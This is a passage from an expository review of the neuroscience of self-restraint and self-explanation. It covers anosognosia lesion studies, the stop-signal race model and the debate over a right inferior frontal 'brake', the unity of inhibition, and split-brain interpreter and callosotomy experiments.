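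Lesion studies also link denial of weakness to damage in several systems rather than to a single damaged checker. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, examined 174 people with right-hemisphere strokes. Denial was associated with damage to, or disconnection of, three systems: one involved in preparing movements, the limbic system, which is important for emotion and memory, and a network that directs attention to unexpected events. They concluded that awareness of one's own movement depends on all three together. Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, compared patients who denied their weakness with 35 who acknowledged it, and also found disconnection in several networks.

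Monai and colleagues estimated the disconnections in these maps from the position of each patient's lesion, without tracing the severed fibres. This assumes that the patient's wiring was typical before the damage. Damage to the left hemisphere often impairs language, which can leave patients unable to express denial of their deficits in speech. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* cites evidence that doctors have underestimated anosognosia in these patients for this reason, so its apparent concentration in patients with right-hemisphere damage may partly reflect which patients could answer questions about their deficits.

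## Experiments on stopping an action

The patients' histories show that restraint can fail, but rarely at which step. To study the steps, psychologists use the stop-signal task, which measures how well people cancel a movement they have already begun to prepare. The task tests a narrow form of restraint, because people only have to withhold a button press, with no temptation to resist and nothing else at stake. But it lets researchers estimate in milliseconds how long stopping takes, and much of the argument over whether the brain has a "brake" relies on this task.

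### The stop-signal task and the race model

In a typical version, arrows appear on a screen one at a time, and the person presses a left or right button to match each arrow as fast as possible. On a quarter to a third of the trials, a tone or a change of colour soon after the arrow means "don't press". The gap between the arrow and this signal is called the stop-signal delay. The computer usually lengthens it by 50 milliseconds after each successful stop and shortens it by 50 milliseconds after each failure, so that everyone fails to stop on about half of the trials with a signal.

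A successful stop produces no response, so there is nothing to time directly. The psychologists Gordon Logan and William Cowan got round this with the race model. The arrow starts a "go" process, the signal starts a "stop" process, and whichever finishes first determines what the person does. A response escapes if

response time < stop-signal delay + stop-signal reaction time

where the stop-signal reaction time, or stopping time for short, is how long the stop process takes.

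Suppose a person's median response time is 450 ms when no stop signal appears, and the person fails to stop half the time when the signal comes 250 ms after the arrow. The responses that were not stopped must be the faster half, those under 450 ms. The stop process therefore finishes 450 ms after the arrow. It started at 250 ms, so it takes about 200 ms.

If the delay is lengthened to 300 ms, the stop process finishes at 500 ms, too late to prevent any response faster than that. If the person's response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 ms, 69% of responses are that fast. The person fails to stop more often because the signal comes later, even though the stop process is as fast as before. A failure rate is therefore little guide to stopping speed unless the delay and the response times are also known.

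In *Functional Organization for Response Inhibition in the Right Inferior Frontal Cortex*, Suda, Osada and colleagues (2020) tested 20 volunteers. The average response time was 458 ms, the average delay 237 ms and the average stopping time 209 ms. Subtracting the average delay from the average response time would give a stopping time of 221 ms, but the team used each person's full spread of response times, which reduces the influence of a few very slow responses.

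The results also matched two predictions of the model. First, failed stops should be faster than ordinary responses, because only fast responses escape being stopped. Failed stops took 426 ms, compared with 458 ms for ordinary responses. Second, longer delays should let slower responses through as well. Failed stops took 457 ms on average at the longer delays and 396 ms at the shorter ones.

The calculation doesn't work if people wait to see whether a signal will appear, because their response times then no longer measure how fast the go process runs. Researchers tell volunteers not to wait, but some still do, and researchers often have to exclude them.

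### Failing to start the stop process

In the simplest form of the race model, the stop process starts every time the signal appears. In practice, the stop process may not start if a person's attention lapses, which researchers call a trigger failure. The person then makes the response, however slow it is.

Trigger failures make people look slower at stopping than they are. In the example with a delay of 250 ms, suppose the stop process never starts on 16% of stop trials. Out of 100 stop trials, 50 fail, and 16 of these are trigger failures. The other 34 failures come from the 84 trials that had a race, so the response won about 40% of the races. On the same bell curve, 40% of responses are faster than about 426 ms. The true stopping time is therefore about 176 ms, and the usual calculation overstates it by about 24 ms.

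Statistical models can distinguish a slow stop process from a trigger failure by the speed of the responses that get through. A slow stop process lets through only responses that finish before it does, while a trigger failure lets through slow responses as well as fast ones.

The most influential evidence in the field comes from a 2003 study by Adam Aron and colleagues, which reported that patients with damage to the right inferior frontal cortex stopped more slowly than healthy people. Choo, Matzke and colleagues (2022), in *Right inferior frontal gyrus damage is associated with impaired initiation*, repeated the study with a method that estimates trigger failures, in which a person fails to start the stop process. They tested 16 patients with damage to this region, 16 with damage elsewhere and 32 healthy people. The right inferior frontal patients had trigger failures on an estimated 16%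 of stop trials, compared with 3% for their healthy counterparts and 2% for the other patients.

The patients' stop process took an estimated 268 ms once it had started, compared with 232 ms in healthy people. The plausible range for that difference ran from 2 ms faster to 73 ms slower, so it is unclear whether the patients were slower. The older method would have estimated their stopping time at 307 ms.

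Choo and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp, looking for beta bursts, which are brief periods of rhythmic activity at roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second. When healthy people successfully stopped after a signal, these bursts became more frequent over the frontal cortex and then over the regions that control movement. The right inferior frontal patients did not show the frontal increase. But on trials when they did have a frontal burst, the increase over the movement regions followed as usual. The researchers concluded that the right inferior frontal region helps start the stopping process and that other regions carry it out.

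I put more weight on the trigger failures than on the claim that the rest of the process is intact. With 16 patients, a modest defect in the later stage could easily go undetected. Half of the patients had also lived with their damage for about twenty years or more, which gave their brains time to reorganise. *Right inferior frontal gyrus implements motor inhibitory control via beta-band oscillations* (Schaum, Pinzuti and colleagues, 2021) supports the opposite conclusion, that the region carries out the inhibition.

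Healthy people vary widely in how reliably they trigger the process of stopping an action. Sebastian, Forstmann and Matzke (2025), in *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway*, analysed brain scans of 113 adults and estimated that individual rates of failure to trigger this process ranged from 2.5% to 45%, with an average of 10.5%. People with more trigger failures had less activity around the subthalamic nucleus when they stopped successfully. Stopping time had little relation to brain activity. Each person had only 32 stop trials, so the individual estimates are rough.

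### The proposed circuit

The subthalamic nucleus belongs to the circuit that most researchers in this field think cancels movements. *β-Bursting as a Sensitive Neural Marker of Inhibitory Control* (2026) sets out the usual account, which runs as follows:

1. The stop signal activates the right inferior frontal cortex.
2. The right inferior frontal cortex activates the pre-supplementary motor area, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobe that helps to prepare actions.
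3. The pre-supplementary motor area excites the subthalamic nucleus.
4. Through the basal ganglia and thalamus, the subthalamic nucleus cuts off the drive to the motor cortex, and the movement does not happen.

The hyperdirect pathway runs from the cortex straight to the subthalamic nucleus, and is called that because it bypasses the striatum. A slower, indirect pathway runs through the striatum. Many researchers think the indirect pathway holds actions back in advance, when a person expects to have to stop.

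The later steps have better support than the earlier ones. Patients with damage to the basal ganglia are slower to stop, as Zhang and colleagues note in their review of brain-imaging studies. Studies disagree about the order of the cortical steps. Choo and colleagues cite electrical stimulation experiments that found a direct connection from the right inferior frontal cortex to the subthalamic nucleus. If so, the pre-supplementary motor area need not be a relay. But *The role of the right inferior frontal gyrus* cites a large scanning study that found the right inferior frontal cortex had no direct influence on the subthalamic nucleus, only an indirect one through the pre-supplementary motor area.

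Recordings now show what the subthalamic nucleus does from moment to moment. In *A cortico-subthalamic circuit rapidly engages and releases inhibition of specific movements*, Soh, Hervault and colleagues (2026) studied 15 people with Parkinson's disease who already had electrodes there as part of their treatment. On most trials, participants pressed buttons with both hands. On some trials a signal appeared, and depending on the signal they had to stop both hands, stop only one, or ignore it and carry on.

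All three signals set off the same early increase in beta bursts in the subthalamic nucleus, and muscle activity dipped even when the person was supposed to ignore the signal. The brain's responses differed only later. When both hands had to stop, bursts stayed above their normal level for over a second. When one or both hands had to continue, the bursts subsided and the movement resumed. This interruption slowed the hand responses, which took 673 ms with no signal, 809 ms with a signal to ignore and 955 ms when one hand had to stop.

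The brain therefore seems to pause movement and then work out whether the pause was necessary. Parkinson's disease affects the basal ganglia, so the timings may differ in healthy people. But a general pause is hard to explain if the brain identifies the stop signal before it inhibits anything.

### A brake, a monitor or a general network

Researchers disagree most about the start of the circuit. In *Right inferior frontal cortex*, Aron, Robbins and Poldrack (2014) argue that the back, lower part of this region engages a brake that can slow, pause or cancel an action. A stop signal, an unexpected event or a rule the person has in mind can trigger the brake.

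Critics have often taken Aron and colleagues to mean that the right inferior frontal cortex (IFC) is a self-sufficient stopping module. Aron and colleagues reply that they "nowhere claimed such a module". Their 2004 review did place inhibition in the "right IFC alone", a phrase that was easy to misread, but they say they meant alone among prefrontal regions. The review also called for research on a wider network.

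Diane Swick and Christopher Chatham think that the right inferior frontal cortex monitors for cues that call for a change of action. Chatham's experiments used a "double go" task, in which people had to finish their response and then repeat it when given a signal. The region was active during both stopping and the "double go" task, but more strongly during the latter.

Aron and colleagues give two main answers. One is that everyone did the double go task first, and brain activity tends to decline with practice, although they know of no study showing this within a single session of stopping. The other is that the signal slowed people's first response, as a brake would. Swick and Chatham found that the region was active even on trials without slowing, but Aron and colleagues say the brake may have come on without having any effect.

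This last answer is possible, but it makes brain scans a weaker test of their theory. If activity can mean a brake that worked, came too late or did nothing, few patterns of activity could count against the theory. They have better evidence from patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain. Responses were slower when two brief electrical pulses were delivered to the region just beforehand than when the pulses went to a control site. It is unclear why disturbing the region would delay a movement if it were only a monitor. Swick and Chatham suspect that the stimulation had non-specific effects.

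Adam Hampshire's group rejects the idea of a specialised region. In their view, several general-purpose networks in the frontal and parietal lobes represent the current task and strengthen activity relevant to it, biasing local competition across the cortex. They see stopping as one case of favouring an unusual option over a habitual one. Hampshire (2015), in *Putting the brakes on inhibitory models of frontal lobe function*, analysed scans from various attention and inhibition tasks and concluded that stopping recruits a mixture of right inferior frontal networks, which other tasks can separate.

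Aron and colleagues object that this account does not specify how attention cancels a movement. I think this is fair, because "tipping the competition" could describe almost any act of control. They also object that an earlier study by Hampshire's group measured seven small regions, none of them where Aron's group locates the brake.

### Changing only the instruction

The clearest way to test these theories is to keep the signals the same and change the task. Hampshire and colleagues did this in *The role of the right inferior frontal gyrus* (2010). Fourteen people saw left and right arrows, some of them followed by an up arrow. In one block they silently counted the up arrows, in another they pressed a button when one appeared, and in the last they had to respond to the left and right arrows but hold back if an up arrow followed.

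The right inferior frontal cortex was active in all three blocks. It was more active for pressing and for holding back than for counting, but the researchers found no difference between pressing and holding back, even though holding back was much harder. People made an average of 14 errors on the 68 up arrows in the holding-back block and fewer than two errors in each of the other blocks. Even with a looser statistical threshold, the researchers found no part of the region that responded more to stopping.

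This is awkward for the brake theory, but the experiment has two problems. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The up arrows also came 300 to 900 ms after the other arrows, and the delay did not adapt to each person's performance. At ordinary response speeds, many people would have pressed the button before the up arrow appeared. Participants failed only about a fifth of the time, which suggests they were waiting for it. If so, the block was a weak test of cancelling a movement already under way.

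Aron and colleagues raise another objection to a similar task. People told to press a button when they see a signal may prepare the movement and hold it back until the signal appears, so the "press" condition would also need a brake. Hampshire and colleagues had already argued that this holding back would happen on every trial, so it would be part of the baseline and could not explain the extra activity when an up arrow appeared.

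Maizey, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical and subcortical functional specificity associated with response inhibition*, ran a stronger version with 30 people. They registered their main hypotheses and methods in advance, which left them less freedom to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. An arrow sometimes changed colour, and depending on the block, people had to stop, add a second response with the thumb or ignore the change. The delays were equivalent in all three conditions, and people stopped on 45% of the stop trials.

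Both sides could find support in the results. About 40% of the right inferior frontal region was active for stopping but not for the double response, and none of it was active only for the double response. The region's two main parts differed: in the front part, 68% of the tissue was active only for stopping and 10% for both tasks, while in the back part, 15% was active only for stopping and 85% for both.

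Aron and colleagues place the brake towards the back, so the specific activity was mostly not where their theory predicts. But Choo and colleagues note that the damage in the 2003 patients was centred on the front part, as it was in their own patients, so the lesion evidence may never have supported a location as far back as the theory proposes.

These percentages count only tissue that passed a statistical threshold, so tissue that narrowly missed it for one task would count as specific to the other. People also succeeded on 93% of double-response trials but on fewer than half of the stop trials, so some of the extra activity may reflect difficulty or mistakes. Maizey and colleagues call the specialisation "far from complete", and they had not planned the comparison between front and back in advance. Even so, this study is better evidence than the one from 2010, and it makes a purely general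 account harder to defend.

Zhang and colleagues pooled brain scans from 225 studies of resisting distraction, withholding a response or cancelling one. All three kinds of task activated the right inferior frontal cortex and nearby insula, along with parts of the right cingulate and parietal cortex. Of these shared areas, 61% lay in a network that helps direct attention to unexpected events, and 26% in the fronto-parietal network. This fits an attentional explanation well, but it is not conclusive. All the studies concerned inhibition, so they cannot show whether a task without it would have activated the same areas.

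### Damage on the left and the right

If the brake is in the right hemisphere, damage to the matching region on the left should do little harm. Swick, Ashley and Turken (2008), in *Left inferior frontal gyrus is critical for response inhibition*, tested 12 patients with such damage. Letters flashed on a screen, and the patients had to press a button for every letter except X. In this go/no-go task, people withhold a response from the start rather than cancel one in progress.

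The patients pressed for X more often than healthy people did. The gap was wider when only 10% of the letters were X than when half were. Pressing becomes more automatic when X is rare. Five patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes performed normally, so frontal damage in general did not explain the difference.

Aron and colleagues suggest that left-sided damage may have affected the patients' ability to keep a verbal rule in mind. That would explain why the patients also made more errors when half of the letters were X, which left them less of a habit to suppress. This alternative is reasonable, and the experiment cannot exclude it. The damage also included the insula, and there was no comparison group with right-sided damage. Swick and colleagues showed that an intact right hemisphere is not always enough for withholding a response, but they did not show that the two hemispheres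 have the same function.

Other lesion studies discussed in the 2014 exchange have even smaller groups. In one by Krämer and colleagues, two of nine patients with left frontal damage were impaired on the stop-signal task, as was one of five with right frontal damage. Three patients with damage to the right inferior frontal cortex itself stopped normally. Aron and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the brain may have reorganised since the injury. They may be right, but if reorganisation can explain normal stopping after damage, lesion studies can hardly ever refute the theory, though they can still support it.

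Molenberghs and colleagues asked patients to respond to every digit except 3. Of 25 patients with right frontal damage, six had lesions that overlapped the proposed brake, and four of those six responded to at least 60% of the 3s. The researchers retested two of them years later. Both still made far too many errors, but they had no trouble when asked to do the reverse and respond only to the rare digit, so they could evidently notice a rare event and act on it. Although it comes from only two people, this is the best evidence that the region does more than monitor.

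Brain scans during a word-based task suggest how the two hemispheres might work together to stop an action. In *Hierarchical Organization of Bilateral Prefrontal‐Basal Ganglia Circuits for Response Inhibition Control* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 20 people pressed a button for real Chinese words and held back for made-up ones. Holding back activated the inferior frontal cortex on both sides. In sessions with faster responses, which should require quicker inhibition, activity in the right side became more closely linked with the basal ganglia, but activity in the left side did not. The researchers concluded that the right side leads and the left side assists. However, reading normally relies on the left hemisphere, so some of the activity there may have come from recognising the words.

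Magnetic stimulation can briefly disturb a healthy brain, which avoids the problem of long-term reorganisation. A 2010 study that Aron co-wrote found that stimulating the right inferior frontal cortex slowed stopping, but also slowed people's second response in a double-response task. Aron and colleagues now suggest that the stimulation may have spread to a neighbouring region.

In the latest experiment, Friehs, Ferrante and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulation success!?*, stimulated the right inferior frontal cortex, a prefrontal region above it, or both, in 30 volunteers. Stopping time fell from 279 ms with sham stimulation to about 233 ms with each type of real stimulation, although the researchers had predicted worse stopping.

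The sham session always came first, so people had more practice by the time they received real stimulation. The researchers thought that practice has little effect on this task, but performance improved by almost the same amount in all three later sessions, whichever region they stimulated. Practice explains the improvement at least as well as stimulation does, so I would not use this result for or against any theory of the region.

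### Whether inhibition is a single ability

All of these studies assume that "inhibition" is a useful name for what the tasks measure. If inhibition is a single ability, people who do well on one inhibition task should tend to do well on the others. Statisticians describe such a pattern with a factor, an unobserved quantity that would explain why scores on several tests are correlated.

In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (2000), Akira Miyake, Naomi Friedman and colleagues gave 137 students nine tasks. Three were meant to measure inhibition: the stop-signal task, the Stroop task, and a task of looking away from a light that suddenly appears. The results fitted a model with related but distinct factors for inhibition, updating memory, and switching between tasks.

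The group's own later work weakened this conclusion. In 2008 they fitted a model with one general factor underlying all nine tasks. Separate factors for updating and switching remained, but the general factor left nothing for a separate inhibition factor to explain. People who were good at "inhibition" seemed to be good at controlling their thoughts and actions in general, which is closer to Hampshire's view.

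Alodie Rey-Mermet, Miriam Gade and Klaus Oberauer (2018), in *Should We Stop Thinking About Inhibition?*, gave 11 inhibition tasks to younger and older adults and found that scores on the different tasks correlated only weakly. The scores were reliable, so measurement noise does not easily explain the weak correlations. The best-fitting model had two factors, stopping dominant responses and resisting distraction, but it explained little of the variation.

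These findings are stronger evidence against a general trait of self-restraint than against a brake. People could have similar brakes and differ mainly in how well they notice signals or remember rules. Zhang and colleagues cite Friedman and Miyake's own suggestion that inhibition tasks involve several processes, including remembering the instruction, detecting a conflict, overcoming the habitual response and choosing the right one. Two tasks could share one of these processes and still give weakly related scores.

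Brain damage can also impair one kind of inhibition and spare another. Ouerfelli‐Ethier, Jurkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Dorsal Posterior Parietal Cortex Lesions Disrupt Spatial‐ but Not Motor‐Based Inhibition*, tested two stroke patients with damage high in the parietal lobes. Healthy people are slower to look at a place where something has just flashed, which probably helps them search new places. The patients had lost this effect in the parts of their vision that the damage affected, but they cancelled eye movements as well as healthy people did. Nobody in the study showed the reverse pattern, so the spatial task may simply have been more sensitive to damage.

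There is evidence, however, that stopping an action and stopping a memory share a controller. *Dynamic targeting enables domain-general inhibitory control over action and thought* (Apšvalka, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) reports right prefrontal activity during both tasks. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, whose researchers found this activity, reports that it was related to how efficiently each person stopped actions and suppressed memories. If the two abilities share a controller, damage to the right prefrontal cortex should impair both, while damage to the motor cortex or the hippocampus should impair only one. Researchers could test this prediction in patients. If the prediction holds, it would also help to explain the weak correlations between tasks, because a person's score would depend on the region under control as well as on the controller.

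### Where the two sides agree

Neither side now claims that one brain region stops actions by itself. Aron and colleagues say that the involvement of a wider network is "well ratified", and Swick and colleagues do not question the importance of the right inferior frontal cortex. Choo and colleagues report some consensus that stopping ends when the basal ganglia interrupt signals from the thalamus to the motor cortex.

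The two sides have also moved closer on monitoring. Aron and colleagues accept that something must detect the signal before the brake can engage, and think a different part of the prefrontal cortex may do this. They also think braking after a sudden signal cannot be separated from noticing that the signal matters. Choo and colleagues reject the claim that the right inferior frontal cortex carries out the stopping, but similarly suggest that its general role may include triggering inhibition after any striking event. The two sides still disagree about whether the region detects the event, engages the brake or does both.

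Researchers who disagree about the region have agreed on how to measure stopping. Aron, Robbins and Poldrack co-wrote *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) with Dora Matzke and Jan Wessel, who later worked with Choo on the study that challenged the brake theory.

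## Experiments on people with disconnected hemispheres

Stop-signal experiments test whether people can cancel an action, but the experimenters don't ask them why they acted. Psychologists have asked that question of a small number of patients whose hemispheres were surgically disconnected. An experimenter can prompt an action through one hemisphere and then ask for an explanation that has to come from the other.

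Callosotomy cuts the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 million or more nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Surgeons use it as a last resort in severe epilepsy, to stop seizures from spreading across the brain, and it is now rare. Patients seem surprisingly normal afterwards. They hold conversations, move in a coordinated way and say they feel no different, and many have jobs, according to *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism* (Marinsek and Gazzaniga, 2016).

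That made Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at Caltech, wonder what the corpus callosum was for. His laboratory cut it in cats and monkeys, along with the crossing of the optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. According to *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020), an animal that had learned a task with one eye could not do it with the other, though it could learn the task again from scratch. In the early 1960s Sperry's student Michael Gazzaniga began testing human patients.

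### Reaching one hemisphere at a time

Surgeons do not cut the crossing of the optic nerves in people, so covering one eye does not limit what a patient sees to one hemisphere. Gazzaniga relied on the layout of the visual system instead. The left hemisphere receives whatever lies to the right of the point a person is looking at, and the right hemisphere receives whatever lies to the left. The patient stares at a dot while a picture or word flashes on one side of it. The flash lasted about 250 milliseconds in the early studies and 100 to 150 in a 1977 study, which left little time for the eyes to move.

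Touch works in a similar way. Each hemisphere receives most of its sensation from the opposite hand and has finer control over that hand. In most people the left hemisphere also controls speech, so without looking, a patient can name a comb held in the right hand but not one held in the left. Michael Miller, who studied under Gazzaniga, says in Fernandez (2025), *New findings in split-brain science*, that a patient asked to use whatever is in the left hand will run the comb through their hair.

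Edward de Haan and colleagues describe a similar demonstration in *Split-Brain* (2020). A patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. His spoken comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

These effects are not obvious in daily life because patients can move their eyes and hear with both ears, so both hemispheres usually receive the same information. *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* adds that patients gradually develop ways of sharing information without the corpus callosum.

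### The chicken claw and the shovel

*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014), a review that Gazzaniga co-wrote, describes the best-known experiment. A patient was shown two pictures at once. A chicken claw on his right reached his left hemisphere, and a snow scene on his left reached his right hemisphere. He then had to point to cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel.

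When the experimenter asked why, the patient answered quickly and confidently that the claw went with the chicken, and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

A summary by Weber State University, *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject*, adds that both hemispheres could see all the cards. The left hemisphere therefore saw the claw, the chicken and the left hand pointing at a shovel, but not the snow scene, which was the real reason for choosing the shovel.

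In another demonstration, LeDoux and other experimenters presented a written command to the right hemisphere of a boy known as P.S. When the words "stand up" appeared on his left, P.S. stood. Asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." In the accounts Gazzaniga co-wrote with Marinsek, the patient instead said he was thirsty and wanted a drink. The two versions may come from different occasions or different patients.

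| Right hemisphere received | Left hemisphere had access to | Patient's action | Patient's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A snow scene | The claw, the cards, the sight of the left hand pointing | Pointed to a shovel | It was for cleaning out the chicken shed |
| The command to stand | The fact that he had stood up | Stood up | He needed to stretch, or wanted a drink |
| The word "smile" | The word "face" and the finished drawing | Drew a smiling face | Nobody wants a sad face around |

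Gazzaniga attributed these explanations to the interpreter, which looks for causes and makes up a story when it lacks them. LeDoux and Gazzaniga originally linked it to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour does not fit their beliefs. On this view, P.S. noticed his body doing something he had not decided to do, and having a reason made that less disturbing.

### What the interpreter result establishes

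The experiments show that a person can explain an action fluently and plausibly without access to its cause. One clear case is enough to establish this. It is much harder to tell how often it happens, because the published descriptions are mostly anecdotes, with no count of how many commands the experimenters gave or how many times the patient answered "I don't know". LeDoux and colleagues say that P.S. gave such explanations "routinely", which suggests they were common but doesn't provide a rate.

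P.S. was also an unusual patient. *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) reports that his right hemisphere understood written and spoken language and could spell out answers with Scrabble letters, although it could not produce speech. No other split-brain patient had shown as much language in the right hemisphere. His first seizures, at about age two, had begun in the left temporal lobe, which may have shifted some of his language to the right. *A Divided Mind* warns that his case shows what is possible in a right hemisphere, but not necessarily what is normal. Few patients could take part in a test that depends on reading a command with the right hemisphere.

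A more basic limit of these cases is that they need not involve a failed check, although Hirstein counts split-brain patients among the people whose false answers get past one. A check has to compare an answer with something, and in the shovel experiment the left hemisphere had no information that contradicted the story about the chicken shed. Even a working check on the story's plausibility would have let it through.

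It is fair to object that he should have noticed that he had no memory of choosing the shovel for that reason, and said so. Perhaps a person with a good sense of their own ignorance would have answered "I don't know". But that would require a check on where an explanation came from, which is different from a check on whether it is plausible. The experiment had no comparison group to show that people with intact brains can check where their explanations came from.

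A better test would give the speaking hemisphere the contradicting facts and see whether the patient still gives the false account. An experiment by Miller's group, which Marinsek and colleagues describe, comes closer to this. Split-brain patients judged stories about characters who meant either to help or to harm, and whose actions either did damage or did not. The patients tended to judge by the danger of the situation, and kept to that judgement after learning what the character had intended. The relevant facts were in the story, but the patients may have had trouble weighing intentions in particular, which is different from failing to revise a conclusion.

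### The right hemisphere as a detector of inconsistency

Marinsek and colleagues think the brain has a check on its hypotheses that depends mainly on the right hemisphere. In their theory, processes in the left hemisphere produce hypotheses to reduce uncertainty, and processes in the right hemisphere compare them with the evidence and reject the ones that don't fit. They describe this as a difference in tendency and accept that each hemisphere can do some of the other's work.

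In a memory experiment by Elizabeth Phelps and Gazzaniga, split-brain patients saw scenes with a common theme and later had to recognise them. They falsely recognised new scenes that fitted the theme when the test pictures went to the left hemisphere, but were accurate when the pictures went to the right. In another experiment, patients saw pairs such as a match and a log and had to pick the result of combining them, in this case a bonfire. They could do this reliably only with the left hemisphere.

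People with damage to the right hemisphere also have trouble giving up a first impression. Hiram Brownell and colleagues gave such patients two sentences that made sense together, but one was misleading on its own. The patients drew more wrong conclusions than healthy people, especially when the misleading sentence came first. This is better evidence for a missing check than the shovel experiment, because these patients had received both sentences.

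Vadim Deglin and Marcel Kinsbourne studied patients receiving electroconvulsive therapy, which can temporarily suppress one hemisphere. They gave the patients problems such as "Every state has a flag. Zambia is a state. Does Zambia have a flag?" One patient answered confidently that it did when the right hemisphere was suppressed, but asked how anyone could know when the left was suppressed.

The first answer was correct. The problem supplied everything needed to solve it, and the patient whose right hemisphere was suppressed used that information properly. Marinsek and colleagues take the second answer as a sign of the right hemisphere's concern for reality, but it shows a reluctance to commit, which is useful in some situations and a mistake in this one. The second answer fits a rival theory at least as well. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal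 cortex* (Goel, 2015) proposes that the right prefrontal cortex keeps several possibilities open and so balances the left hemisphere's tendency to settle on one.

Two experiments with magnetic stimulation count against the theory more directly. Takeo Tsujii and colleagues disrupted the left or right inferior frontal cortex in healthy people, who then judged whether arguments were valid. People tend to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. If the right hemisphere favours real-world knowledge, disrupting it should weaken this bias. Instead, disrupting the right side strengthened the bias, and disrupting the left side removed it. Marinsek and colleagues call this the strongest evidence against their proposal. They suggest that the right side may also suppress irrelevant information, which would explain the result but makes the theory harder to test.

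Another problem is that split-brain patients are not prone to delusions, as we would expect them to be if the left hemisphere relied on the right to reject bad explanations. Marinsek and colleagues answer that a delusion requires two faults: a strange experience that calls for explanation, and a failure to reject a bad explanation. Split-brain patients may have only the second. They also acknowledge that the left hemisphere probably keeps some ability to evaluate its own conclusions. If so, the shovel story is even weaker evidence of a missing check, because the patient may have been able to check the explanation and had no reason to reject it.

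### One mind or two

When P.S. spelled out answers with Scrabble letters, his right hemisphere seemed to have its own opinions. Asked what job he would choose, he spelled "automobile race", but in speech he said he wanted to be a draftsman. In one session he rated words from good to bad, and he consistently gave worse ratings to words presented to his right hemisphere. About a month later, with different words and a different scale, the two hemispheres' ratings agreed on 12 of 16 words. LeDoux and colleagues concluded that each hemisphere had its own sense of self and its own way of valuing things.

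Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this view in 2017. De Haan, who has worked with them, summarises the case in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). In extensive tests, two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right, as the classic studies predict. But they could report that something had appeared anywhere in view, and they did well above chance at identifying where it was, how it was oriented and what it was. It made no difference whether they answered in speech or with the left or right hand.

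This held even when the patients were highly confident, so their answers are less likely to have been lucky guesses. De Haan concludes that the operation divides perception but does not necessarily create two conscious agents.

Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz suspect cross-cueing, in which a patient uses signals outside the brain to pass information between the hemispheres. For instance, one hemisphere can start a small movement that the other detects by feel or by sight. Poor gaze control could have the same effect, because if the eyes drift towards a picture on the left, it reaches the left hemisphere too. Miller's group has since tracked the eyes of some patients in Germany who had recently had the surgery while they did a computerised version of Pinto's task, and found no sign of unified control. But the two groups studied different patients, and those who have lived with a divided brain for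 longer may have developed better workarounds.

Researchers can use the interpreter result without settling how many minds a split-brain patient has. But that debate shows that they cannot assume the left hemisphere lacked the information and need to test this in each patient. The 1977 team did so for the questions they put to P.S., who could not name the words they had flashed to his right hemisphere.

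### A patient with one centimetre left

If cutting the whole corpus callosum divides the brain's information, one might expect cutting most of it to divide most of the information. Anatomy suggests that the kind of information divided would depend on which fibres are cut. Fibres towards the front link frontal regions, those further back carry touch, and the splenium, at the very back, carries vision.

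Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested this on four patients in Germany. The corpus callosum was completely cut in three of them, NR, TJ and LJ. The surgeon had meant to do the same for the fourth, BT, but left about a centimetre of the splenium intact because a nearby artery became congested. The researchers predicted that BT would pass the visual tests and fail the rest.

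Researchers compared tasks that a patient could do within one hemisphere with tasks that required information to cross between hemispheres. They counted a patient as disconnected on a task if the patient beat chance when one hemisphere was enough but not when information had to cross. In the visual test, an experimenter held up one to five fingers at the edge of the patient's view and the patient said how many. A guess would be right 20% of the time. In a variant, the patient said whether the number of fingers was the same on both sides, and a guess would be right half the time.

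To test touch, the experimenter tapped one of the blindfolded patient's fingers, and the patient indicated the same place on the same hand or on the other one. Patients also named objects by feel, copied patterns with coloured blocks using one hand, and made gestures such as a thumbs-up on a spoken command. The cells below give the score within one hemisphere, then the score across hemispheres. The row for comparing fingers has only one score because that task always requires information to cross between hemispheres.

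| Task | Chance | BT (splenium spared) | NR (complete) | TJ (complete) | LJ (complete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count fingers | 20% | 4/4, 4/4 | 4/5, 2/5 | 3/3, 0/3 | No data |
| Compare fingers on two sides | 50% | 9/10 | 4/10 | No data | 2/4 |
| Locate a touch | 20% (BT, LJ) or 25% (NR, TJ) | 10/10, 10/10 | 7/8, 3/8 | 26/26, 4/30 | 3/4, 0/3 |
| Name an object by feel | 20% | 5/5, 4/5 | 5/5, 3/5 | 6/6, 0/1 | 4/5, 1/5 |
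| Copy a block pattern | Undefined | 8/8, 8/8 | 8/8, 8/8 | 5/6, 0/2 | No data |
| Gesture on command | Undefined | 6/6, 6/6 | 6/6, 5/6 | 3/3, 4/12 | 3/4, 0/3 |

BT showed no disconnection on any test. The touch test gives the clearest contrast because it had the most trials. The disconnection score is the proportion correct within one hemisphere minus the proportion correct across hemispheres, so 0 means no disconnection and 1 means complete disconnection. On touch, BT scored 0, NR 0.5, LJ 0.75 and TJ about 0.87.

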